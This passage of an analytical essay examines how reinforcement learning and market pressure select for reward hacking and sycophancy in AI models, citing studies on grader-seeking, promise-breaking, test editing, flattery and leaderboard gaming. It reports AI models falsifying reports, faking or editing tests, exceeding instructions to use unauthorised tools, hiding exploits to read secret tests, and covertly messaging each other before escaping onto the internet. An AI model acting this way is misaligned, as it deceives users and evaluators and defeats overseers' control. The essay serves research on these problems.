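Mallen and Shlegeris concede much of this. They think many current models finish training without some hacks that would have earned more reward, because the models never tried them. A model might also be penalized a few times for a hack early on and never try it again, although a subtler version would have scored better. If motives depend heavily on such accidents, they write, their behavioral selection model won't help much in predicting them. They treat fitness as one influence among several, alongside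 what the AI learned from text before reinforcement learning began. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* (2026) adds that the behavioral selection model leaves out how an AI's own reflection might change its motives.

One reply is that training can strengthen behaviour the model has never tried. The same weights produce many different responses, so rewarding one shortcut may make related shortcuts more likely elsewhere. An agent might also develop a hack in stages, earning a little more first by reading the tests closely, then by writing code to fit them, and only later by editing them.

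Current models also think about the grader fairly often. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) examined OpenAI's o3 model at two stages of its training. In tests designed to elicit this behaviour, the models reasoned explicitly about the grader in 30–32% of transcripts and took a final action aimed at the grader in 39–42%. They searched for the grading program or read it in up to a third of samples. The exploration objection is still a good reason to doubt that a model will find one particular elaborate hack, but a much weaker reason to doubt that training can strengthen a general interest in the grader, which these models already show.

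### Whether later training sides with the grader

It is hard to tell a reward-seeker from a well-intentioned model when the grader rewards what the developers want. Højmark and colleagues therefore changed what models had learned about their graders. They trained one copy of a model on invented documents in which the grader prefers one style of code and users prefer another, and a second copy on documents with the preferences reversed. If both copies wrote code in the style the grader supposedly preferred, the model was putting the grader's preference ahead of the users'.

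The gap between the copies can be written as

*R*(grader prefers A, users prefer B) − *R*(grader prefers B, users prefer A),

where *R* is how often the model uses style A. Reversing both preferences was necessary because of a problem in earlier trials. When documents covered only one party's preference, models tended to infer that everyone shared it.

The researchers tested the method on three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b. They had trained one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method correctly identified whom each version had learned to please. On three other tests, it still worked for two of the versions, but the one trained to please users slightly favoured the grader. That version had learned its role least well, and the original model already leaned towards the grader.

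Højmark and colleagues then applied the method to four stages of an o3 training run focused on capabilities, with no safety training. They compared the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and European law in every pairing, using three harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. Running each comparison in both directions required 36 retrained models per stage. Across 14 coding tests, models from later stages favored the grader more strongly. The gaps between the other three parties changed much less, so later models weren't just more responsive to anything they read. The increase was clear on short Python tasks and on a test of promise-keeping, but results were mixed on two of the other main tests.

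The test of promise-keeping also measured dishonesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, and then choose between breaking the promise and leaving the task unfinished. In one set of documents, the grader rewarded finishing tasks while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. In the other, the preferences were reversed. The table shows how often each model broke its promise.

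| Stage of training | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

A second test, in which the model could avoid trouble by falsifying reports to a regulator, showed a similar pattern. In one transcript from the first test, the late model recalled that the leadership treats broken promises as failures, reasoned that the grader would run unit tests, and broke its promise.

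The 87% was close to how often the late model had broken promises before it read any of the documents. So most of its response came from learning that the grader rewards honesty, which made it break fewer promises than the early model did. Sensitivity to the grader can therefore improve behaviour while the grader rewards the right thing, but the good behaviour may disappear when the model expects a different grader or none.

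These results come from one training run of one family of models, mostly on short programming tasks. The documents may also have changed the models in other ways. Højmark and colleagues suspect that so much text about honesty made promise-keeping more salient in general, because the early model broke fewer promises after reading either set. They examined several other explanations for the rise, including longer reasoning and better recall of the documents, and found none adequate.

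In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to repeat the study on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers have published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. Olmo's training may not have favoured reward-seeking, or the invented documents may not have worked well on it. Højmark and colleagues had warned that a negative result on a new model would be hard to interpret, because they had needed many attempts to get their own method working. The rise in o3 is good evidence that reinforcement learning can increase reward-seeking, but it doesn't show that this usually happens.

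### From hacking tests to wider misconduct

Training that rewards a particular hack seems to encourage reward-seeking more generally. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5 on programming tasks that they could pass by editing the test files, and both learned to do so. Højmark and colleagues gave the original and trained versions a choice between two ways of building lists in Python. The average shift towards the grader's supposed preference rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5.

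The invented documents never mentioned editing tests, so the larger shift can't be a repeat of the same trick. The models seem to have learned something broader about pleasing graders. Redwood had independently noticed that gpt-oss-120b was quicker to learn to seek reward and reasoned about it more openly, which fits the difference between the two models.

MacDiarmid and colleagues found in 2025 that models that learned to hack in training environments like those developers use for real products then misbehaved in situations unrelated to the hacks. Højmark and colleagues explain this as a conflict between what the developers intend and what training rewards. Each successful hack strengthens a tendency to pursue the grader's approval against the developers' wishes, and that tendency can affect the model's behavior on other tasks.

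*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) suggests another way this could happen. It proposes that a language model learns to simulate many characters from its training text, and that later training selects and refines one of them as the assistant. If that is right, rewarding cheating might strengthen a character who cheats, along with whatever else such characters tend to do. The two explanations are compatible, since the character could be one that cares about pleasing graders.

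Both explanations help make sense of a surprising remedy called inoculation prompting, in which developers change the training instructions to permit the hack. MacDiarmid and colleagues were among several groups to study it, and Højmark and colleagues report that it partly prevents the wider misconduct. The model can still earn reward by hacking, but it no longer has to disobey to do so. In terms of the Price equation, the new instructions weaken the covariance between high reward and disobedience. According to Redwood Research, this can make well-behaved motives nearly as fit as reward-seeking.

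Inoculation doesn't remove the hack, and may leave the model more likely to use it wherever it seems to be allowed. Højmark and colleagues note that it can also fail to prevent bad behaviour in other situations. Repairing the grader changes the selection criterion, so it is the more direct solution when developers know where the errors are. Penalising only the hacks they can see may instead produce hidden ones. Mallen and Shlegeris warn that such training can teach a model to behave well only when it is being tested.

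## What users, buyers and developers select for

After a developer releases a model, users decide whether to keep using it, businesses decide whether to buy it or a rival's, and the developer decides which version to keep and build on. Whether this market selection removes a reward hack depends largely on whether people can see the hack and whether they mind it. A programmer whose software crashes may discover that an agent faked the tests, but someone who gets flattering advice may just enjoy it.

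The evidence consists of a few public episodes and tests of particular models. Nobody has compared similar markets with and without competition, so it is often unclear whether a developer fixed a fault because it feared losing customers or because its staff objected to the fault.

### The update that flattered users

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it flattered and agreed with users too much. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. VentureBeat (2025) describes widespread reports that it praised almost any idea and supported delusions.

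OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, and this update added one based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Each of the company's changes had looked beneficial by itself, but it believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose the main signal scores a candid answer 0.1 points higher than a flattering one, while users' ratings score the flattering answer 0.3 points higher. If the ratings have weight *v* and the main signal has weight 1 − *v*, flattery earns more reward when

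0.3*v* > 0.1(1 − *v*),

which means when *v* is above 25%. If *v* starts at 10%, a change that adds ten percentage points leaves candour ahead. Two such changes raise *v* to 30%, and training then strengthens flattery.

The update did well in OpenAI's automated tests, and the small number of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no pre-release test for sycophancy. It released the update because users had responded well.

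The rollout finished on a Friday. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about a day. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that the update clearly violated the company's own specification, which has a section on avoiding sycophancy.

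The A/B test, the closest thing to a market trial, favoured the flattering version. OpenAI's staff withdrew the update after complaints, too soon for rivals to have won many customers, so market selection did not remove it. Competition may still have influenced the staff indirectly, if they acted partly to avoid losing customers later.

OpenAI admitted in its first statement that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" (quoted in Willison, 2025). It acted so quickly that nobody found out whether customers would have come to depend on the flattery or tired of it after a few months, in which case the market would eventually have corrected it.

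### Programmers and faked tests

Programmers are more likely to notice a hack, because faulty code often fails when someone uses it. In early 2025, many complained that Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote code to pass particular tests without solving the underlying problem. When Anthropic announced Claude 4 that May, it said the new models were 65% less likely than Claude 3.7 Sonnet to use shortcuts or loopholes on tasks especially prone to them.

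This episode fits the elimination argument better than the GPT-4o update does. Customers bore the loss, could recognise it, and could switch to a competitor's coding tool. A better variant appeared within about three months. However, it appeared because Anthropic trained it, and the company would have had reasons to reduce cheating even without rivals.

The 65% figure also comes from Anthropic, which was selling the new models. It is a relative reduction, so it could mean a fall from 60% of attempts to 21%, or from 1% to 0.35%. It does not cover hacks outside the tasks that Anthropic chose.

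Later evidence suggests that correction can fail in settings that evaluators don't check. Rogero (2026) reviews this evidence in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. The review includes the experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues, in which learning to hack led to wider misconduct. Further training on human ratings stopped the misconduct in casual chats but not in more complex tasks. A customer who judged such a model by chatting with it would have thought the problem was solved.

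### A model that never reached customers

In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra. The model was better than its predecessors at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help, according to *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026). But OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said it was less honest about what it had and hadn't done, and more likely to continue tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe.

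OpenAI shelved a new model after its researchers raised concerns during internal testing. Customers never had access to the model, so their choices can't have removed it. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, reports that OpenAI confirmed the decision the same day the news broke.

Competition probably made the decision harder, because a company that holds back its best model risks losing business to one that doesn't. In August, OpenAI had paused some work on its models just days after Anthropic insisted that its own safety measures were good enough to continue. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) pointed out that this could put the two companies on different release schedules while both prepared to go public.

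OpenAI was under other pressures, though. Japan Today's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* reports that the company had paused training its most advanced models the week before, after disclosing that AI agents had exceeded their instructions and entered government websites without authorisation. AI executives were due to meet President Trump the day after the announcement. Besides the test results, concern about regulation or the company's reputation may have influenced the decision.

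Jain described the new model as more persistent, and said that OpenAI had to balance this against unauthorised behaviour. Persistence and overstepping may be correlated, because an agent that keeps looking for ways around an obstacle will finish more tasks but will also more often use tools that nobody told it to use. Buyers who compared agents only by how many tasks they finished would then select for both, so a separate test for overstepping is useful.

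Shelving a model protects customers from that model, but the next one may have the same fault unless developers change whatever produced it. OpenAI said it would work on the safety of future models, and it released GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

The company has also begun to apply such judgements earlier. OpenAI says its precautions for GPT-6 Astra, an earlier model, include an alignment test that can block even internal use. On the day of the GPT-6.1 decision, it published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argues that developers should have to document the safety of any advanced reinforcement learning run before continuing it. These checks don't depend on customers noticing a fault, but they can still miss a model that behaves well only when it recognises a test.

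### Flattery that people prefer

Experiments suggest that people object to blatant flattery but often prefer flattery that seems to be good advice. The complaints about GPT-4o therefore may not mean that users will reject flattering models in general.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, found that 11 widely used models affirmed users' actions 47% more often than human advisers did on general requests for advice. They also tested the models on 2,000 posts from an online forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong, choosing only posts where the forum had judged the poster to be at fault. On average, the models sided with the poster in 51% of these cases.

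In the researchers' first experiment on the effects, 804 people imagined themselves in one of these quarrels and read an AI's reply that either supported them or agreed with the forum. In the second, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with an AI over eight rounds. The researchers had set up one version of the AI to be about as approving as commercial models and another to be less approving.

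| Effect of the flattering version | Imagined quarrel | Real quarrel |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that one was in the right | 62% higher | 25% higher |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | 28% lower | 10% lower |
| Rated quality of the response | 9% higher | 9% higher |

People also trusted the flattering version more and were more willing to use it again. These effects varied little with personality, age or attitudes to AI. Cheng, Lee and colleagues expanded the work to three experiments with a total of 2,405 people before publishing it in *Science* (2026).

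Developers may train on ratings like these, as OpenAI did with the thumbs-up button, or users may return to the model that pleased them. In both cases flattery raises a model's fitness, so the third condition for removal is not met. Cheng and colleagues warn that, for the same reason, developers have little incentive to reduce flattery.

The experiments don't show how strong this selection is in practice. Each participant used only one version, so nobody had to choose between a flattering and a candid adviser. People reported what they intended to do, but the experiments ended too soon to show whether they used it again or whether their relationships suffered. A preference that appears after one conversation could weaken if the advice turns out badly.

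However, it is hard to learn from bad advice. Someone who refuses to apologise and loses a friend never sees what an apology would have achieved. Part of the harm also falls on the friend, who doesn't rate the AI. The flattering model mentioned the other person and their point of view less often, which gave users less reason to think about this harm.

Knowing about the problem may not be enough, either. Dan Jurafsky, the study's senior author, told Stanford University (2026) that users are aware that models flatter them. People may still enjoy an AI's praise when they know it is exaggerated, unlike a reed warbler, which can't know that a cuckoo chick's call exaggerates its hunger.

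#### Protests over GPT-4o

Users' attachment to GPT-4o became obvious when OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT in August 2025, as it introduced GPT-5. Many users protested, and some said they had lost a friend. Within days, OpenAI restored the model for paying subscribers. It withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT again in February 2026, amid further protests, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day.

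The protests show that users can also press a developer to keep a model, but they don't show that users wanted flattery. OpenAI had already withdrawn the most sycophantic version, and people gave other reasons for preferring GPT-4o, such as its warmth, its writing style and their familiarity with it. These qualities may be hard to separate from flattery, in which case removing the flattery could drive away customers who valued the other qualities.

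The 0.1% figure doesn't establish how popular the model was, because free users could no longer choose it and subscribers had to select it from a menu, while the newer model appeared by default. Most people use the default, so a developer's choice of default can outweigh many users' preferences.

### Votes on a leaderboard

Developers also compete for places on public leaderboards, which buyers use as a proxy for quality. On LMArena, one of the best known, visitors ask a question, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. When Meta released its Llama 4 models in April 2025, it advertised an LMArena score that put one of them in second place.

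The model with that score was an experimental version that Meta had tuned for conversation, not the version people could download. The experimental version tended to give long, enthusiastic answers with many emojis. The downloadable version ranked about 32nd when it joined the leaderboard. Here the company was exploiting the proxy, whether or not it meant to mislead anyone, and buyers who relied on the ranking were at risk.

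*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), by Shivalika Singh, Yiyang Nan and colleagues, found that Meta privately tested 27 variants on LMArena before releasing Llama 4. The leaderboard let some companies test many models and publish only the scores they liked. This raises the published score even if all the variants are equally good, because the company can pick the one that scored highest by chance.

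Suppose all 27 variants deserve the same score, but chance shifts each measured score with a standard deviation of 10 points. The highest score will then be about 20 points too high on average. On LMArena's scale, a 20-point lead means winning about 53% of votes against the other model. Luck alone can't explain a drop of 30 places if the models in between were far apart, but it could matter a great deal among closely ranked models. Some of Alchian's coin tossers were likewise bound to keep playing for years by luck.

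Meta's variants also differed from one another, so when Meta chose among them, it selected for whatever voters liked. Voters compare answers quickly and often can't check the facts. A company that tunes its model to win their votes may make it more pleasant, more accurate or merely more enthusiastic in tone, and no one can tell which from the score.

The correction came from people who compared the two versions and published their findings. LMArena said that Meta should have made the customisation clearer, and changed its rules. This removed much of the advantage of that trick, but a model that voters prefer for its style will still rise in the rankings.

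### How often released models hack

Many hacks don't please customers but go unnoticed. Researchers read through agents' work looking for cheating to find out how common these hacks are. Rogero collects results from several of these researchers, including METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models; Cursor, which makes a coding tool; and Transluce, a research organisation.

| Source | What it examined | Result |
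|---|---|---|
| METR, early 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6's attempts at tasks in an early version of a test called MirrorCode | About 80% included an attempt to hack |
| Anthropic, March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6's runs of BrowseComp, a test of web research | 2 successful and 16 failed attempts to recover the answers |
| Cursor, June 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 Max's successful solutions in SWE-bench Pro, a programming test | 63% retrieved a known solution |
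| Transluce, August 2026 | Real coding sessions with users | Nearly 2% involved severe cheating |

Transluce's result is the most relevant to customers because it comes from real work. Transluce looked for agents that exaggerated their success or weakened the checks on their work, and found high rates of both, although it judged only a small share of sessions to be flagrant or highly consequential. In the tests in the other rows, a model's score depends on a single automated grader, which may encourage reward hacking more than most customers' requests do.

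Telling models not to cheat has had little effect in some tests. METR reported in 2025 that models reward hacked in 80% of attempts at one task under the original instructions. The rate was still 80% when METR asked them not to cheat, 70% when it asked them not to reward hack, and 95% when it asked them to use only methods that the task's designer probably intended.

#### From accidents to plans

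The clearest change between generations is that models now hack more deliberately. *Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs* describes older hacks as mostly accidents, found by trying actions at random. Recent models often reason about how they will be evaluated and then take several steps to raise their score. In a benchmark by Kunvar Thaman that Rogero cites, 72% of hacking episodes included an explicit rationale, often presenting the exploit as legitimate problem-solving.

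Models may also look for another way to cheat when developers block the first. Qwen's developers blocked certain commands that their agents could use to fetch code from GitHub, where many finished solutions are available, and the agents tried other commands. In June 2026, METR found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had put hidden exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal a task's secret tests.

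This can become serious, as in Rogero's account of the events before the Hugging Face break-in. For more than two months, OpenAI's models exploited an internal software management system during training, using it to pass messages to one another and later gaining administrator control. OpenAI discovered this only when the system crashed in early July. The company removed the models' access, fixed the weaknesses and continued training. Within days the models had found a new way to communicate through the same system, and shortly afterwards they broke out onto the internet.

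OpenAI had removed the route, but the models still tended to look for one. Training them while their hacks succeeded may have strengthened that tendency. OpenAI reports that after the incident it paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks, and held back certain larger runs for longer while it set stricter requirements.

#### Why the rates don't form a trend

The published rates can't be used to judge whether competition is making released models more honest, because they have different denominators. METR's 80% is a share of attempts, Cursor's 63% is a share of successes, and Transluce's 2% is a share of sessions. A model that looked up 63% of its successful solutions would have succeeded that way in about 32% of attempts if it solved half its tasks, and in about 50% if it solved 80% of them.

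The studies also count different behaviors. Looking up a published solution invalidates a test of skill, but a customer who only wants working code might not object. Lying about whether the code works is worse for the customer, even if it happens much less often. Cursor used another AI model to judge what the agents had done, so its result depends partly on how well that model can distinguish copying from independent work.

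The same model can cheat at very different rates on easy and hard tasks. Thaman found that models which don't hack standard tasks may start hacking again on harder versions. Suppose a model and its successor both cheat whenever they get stuck and never otherwise. If the first model gets stuck on 60% of the tasks in a test and the successor on 20%, the rate of cheating will fall by two thirds, even though the successor is just as willing to cheat. If the successor is then given harder work and gets stuck 60% of the time, the rate will return to 60%.

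This may partly explain why researchers disagree about whether more capable models hack more. Cursor found that they generally do, except among OpenAI's GPT models. *ImpossibleBench*, which measures how readily models exploit test cases, found a similar pattern except among Claude models, while *SpecBench* found less hacking in more capable models. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on METR's standard set of software tasks more often than any other public model tested the same way. A newer model can therefore hack more than its predecessors, but nobody can combine these results into a general rate of improvement or decline.

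A better test would give successive models the same tasks, tools and graders, and count how often each model cheats when it can't find an honest solution. To measure market selection, researchers would also need to know whether customers abandoned the models that cheated more, which none of these studies measured.

### Users as hosts

Users judge an answer by how convincing and agreeable it is, often because checking it would take longer than writing it. In some ways, users and evaluators are like warblers that feed a cuckoo chick in response to its begging calls, with the model as the cuckoo.

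Checking an agent's work is worthwhile only if it prevents enough harm to justify the expense. Suppose a company pays $100 to have someone review each job, 2% of jobs contain severe cheating, and the reviewer catches half of those cases. Each review then has a 1% chance of preventing a severe failure, so it pays for itself only if such a failure would cost more than $10,000. A company with less at stake would do better to accept the work unchecked, and the agent would continue to be rewarded for cheating.

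The cuckoo comparison fits flattery less well. A warbler that could recognise a cuckoo chick would usually benefit from doing so, but a person who recognises flattery may decide to keep it. Unlike a cuckoo, the model also does useful work, and users can't get that work without the flattery and cheating. A user might reasonably keep a model that seriously cheats in one session out of 50 if it saves enough time in the other 49.

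Breeding AI also differs from an arms race between wild species. A cuckoo succeeds entirely at its host's expense, whereas a model has successors only if a developer builds on it, and the developer wants customers to come back. That incentive protects users from faults that eventually drive them away, but much less from faults they like or never discover.

Buyers can also share what they know. Some birds learn from their neighbours to attack cuckoos, and people can go further by publishing a test that everyone can use. If a reliable test for faked code cost $50,000 to build and 1,000 companies split the cost, each would pay $50, so checking could be worthwhile even for companies that couldn't justify building a test alone. In the Llama 4 episode, a few people's comparisons were similarly enough to warn everyone who used the leaderboard.

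Courts and regulators can make a developer pay for harm that users didn't notice at the time or that fell on someone else. That would give the developer a financial reason to select against the flaw that caused the harm, even if customers kept rating the model highly. In August 2025, the parents of a 16-year-old boy who had died by suicide sued OpenAI, alleging that GPT-4o had validated his suicidal thoughts. But a plaintiff has to trace a loss to the model, which is easier when an agent has deleted a company's files than when a friendship has ended after months of flattering advice.
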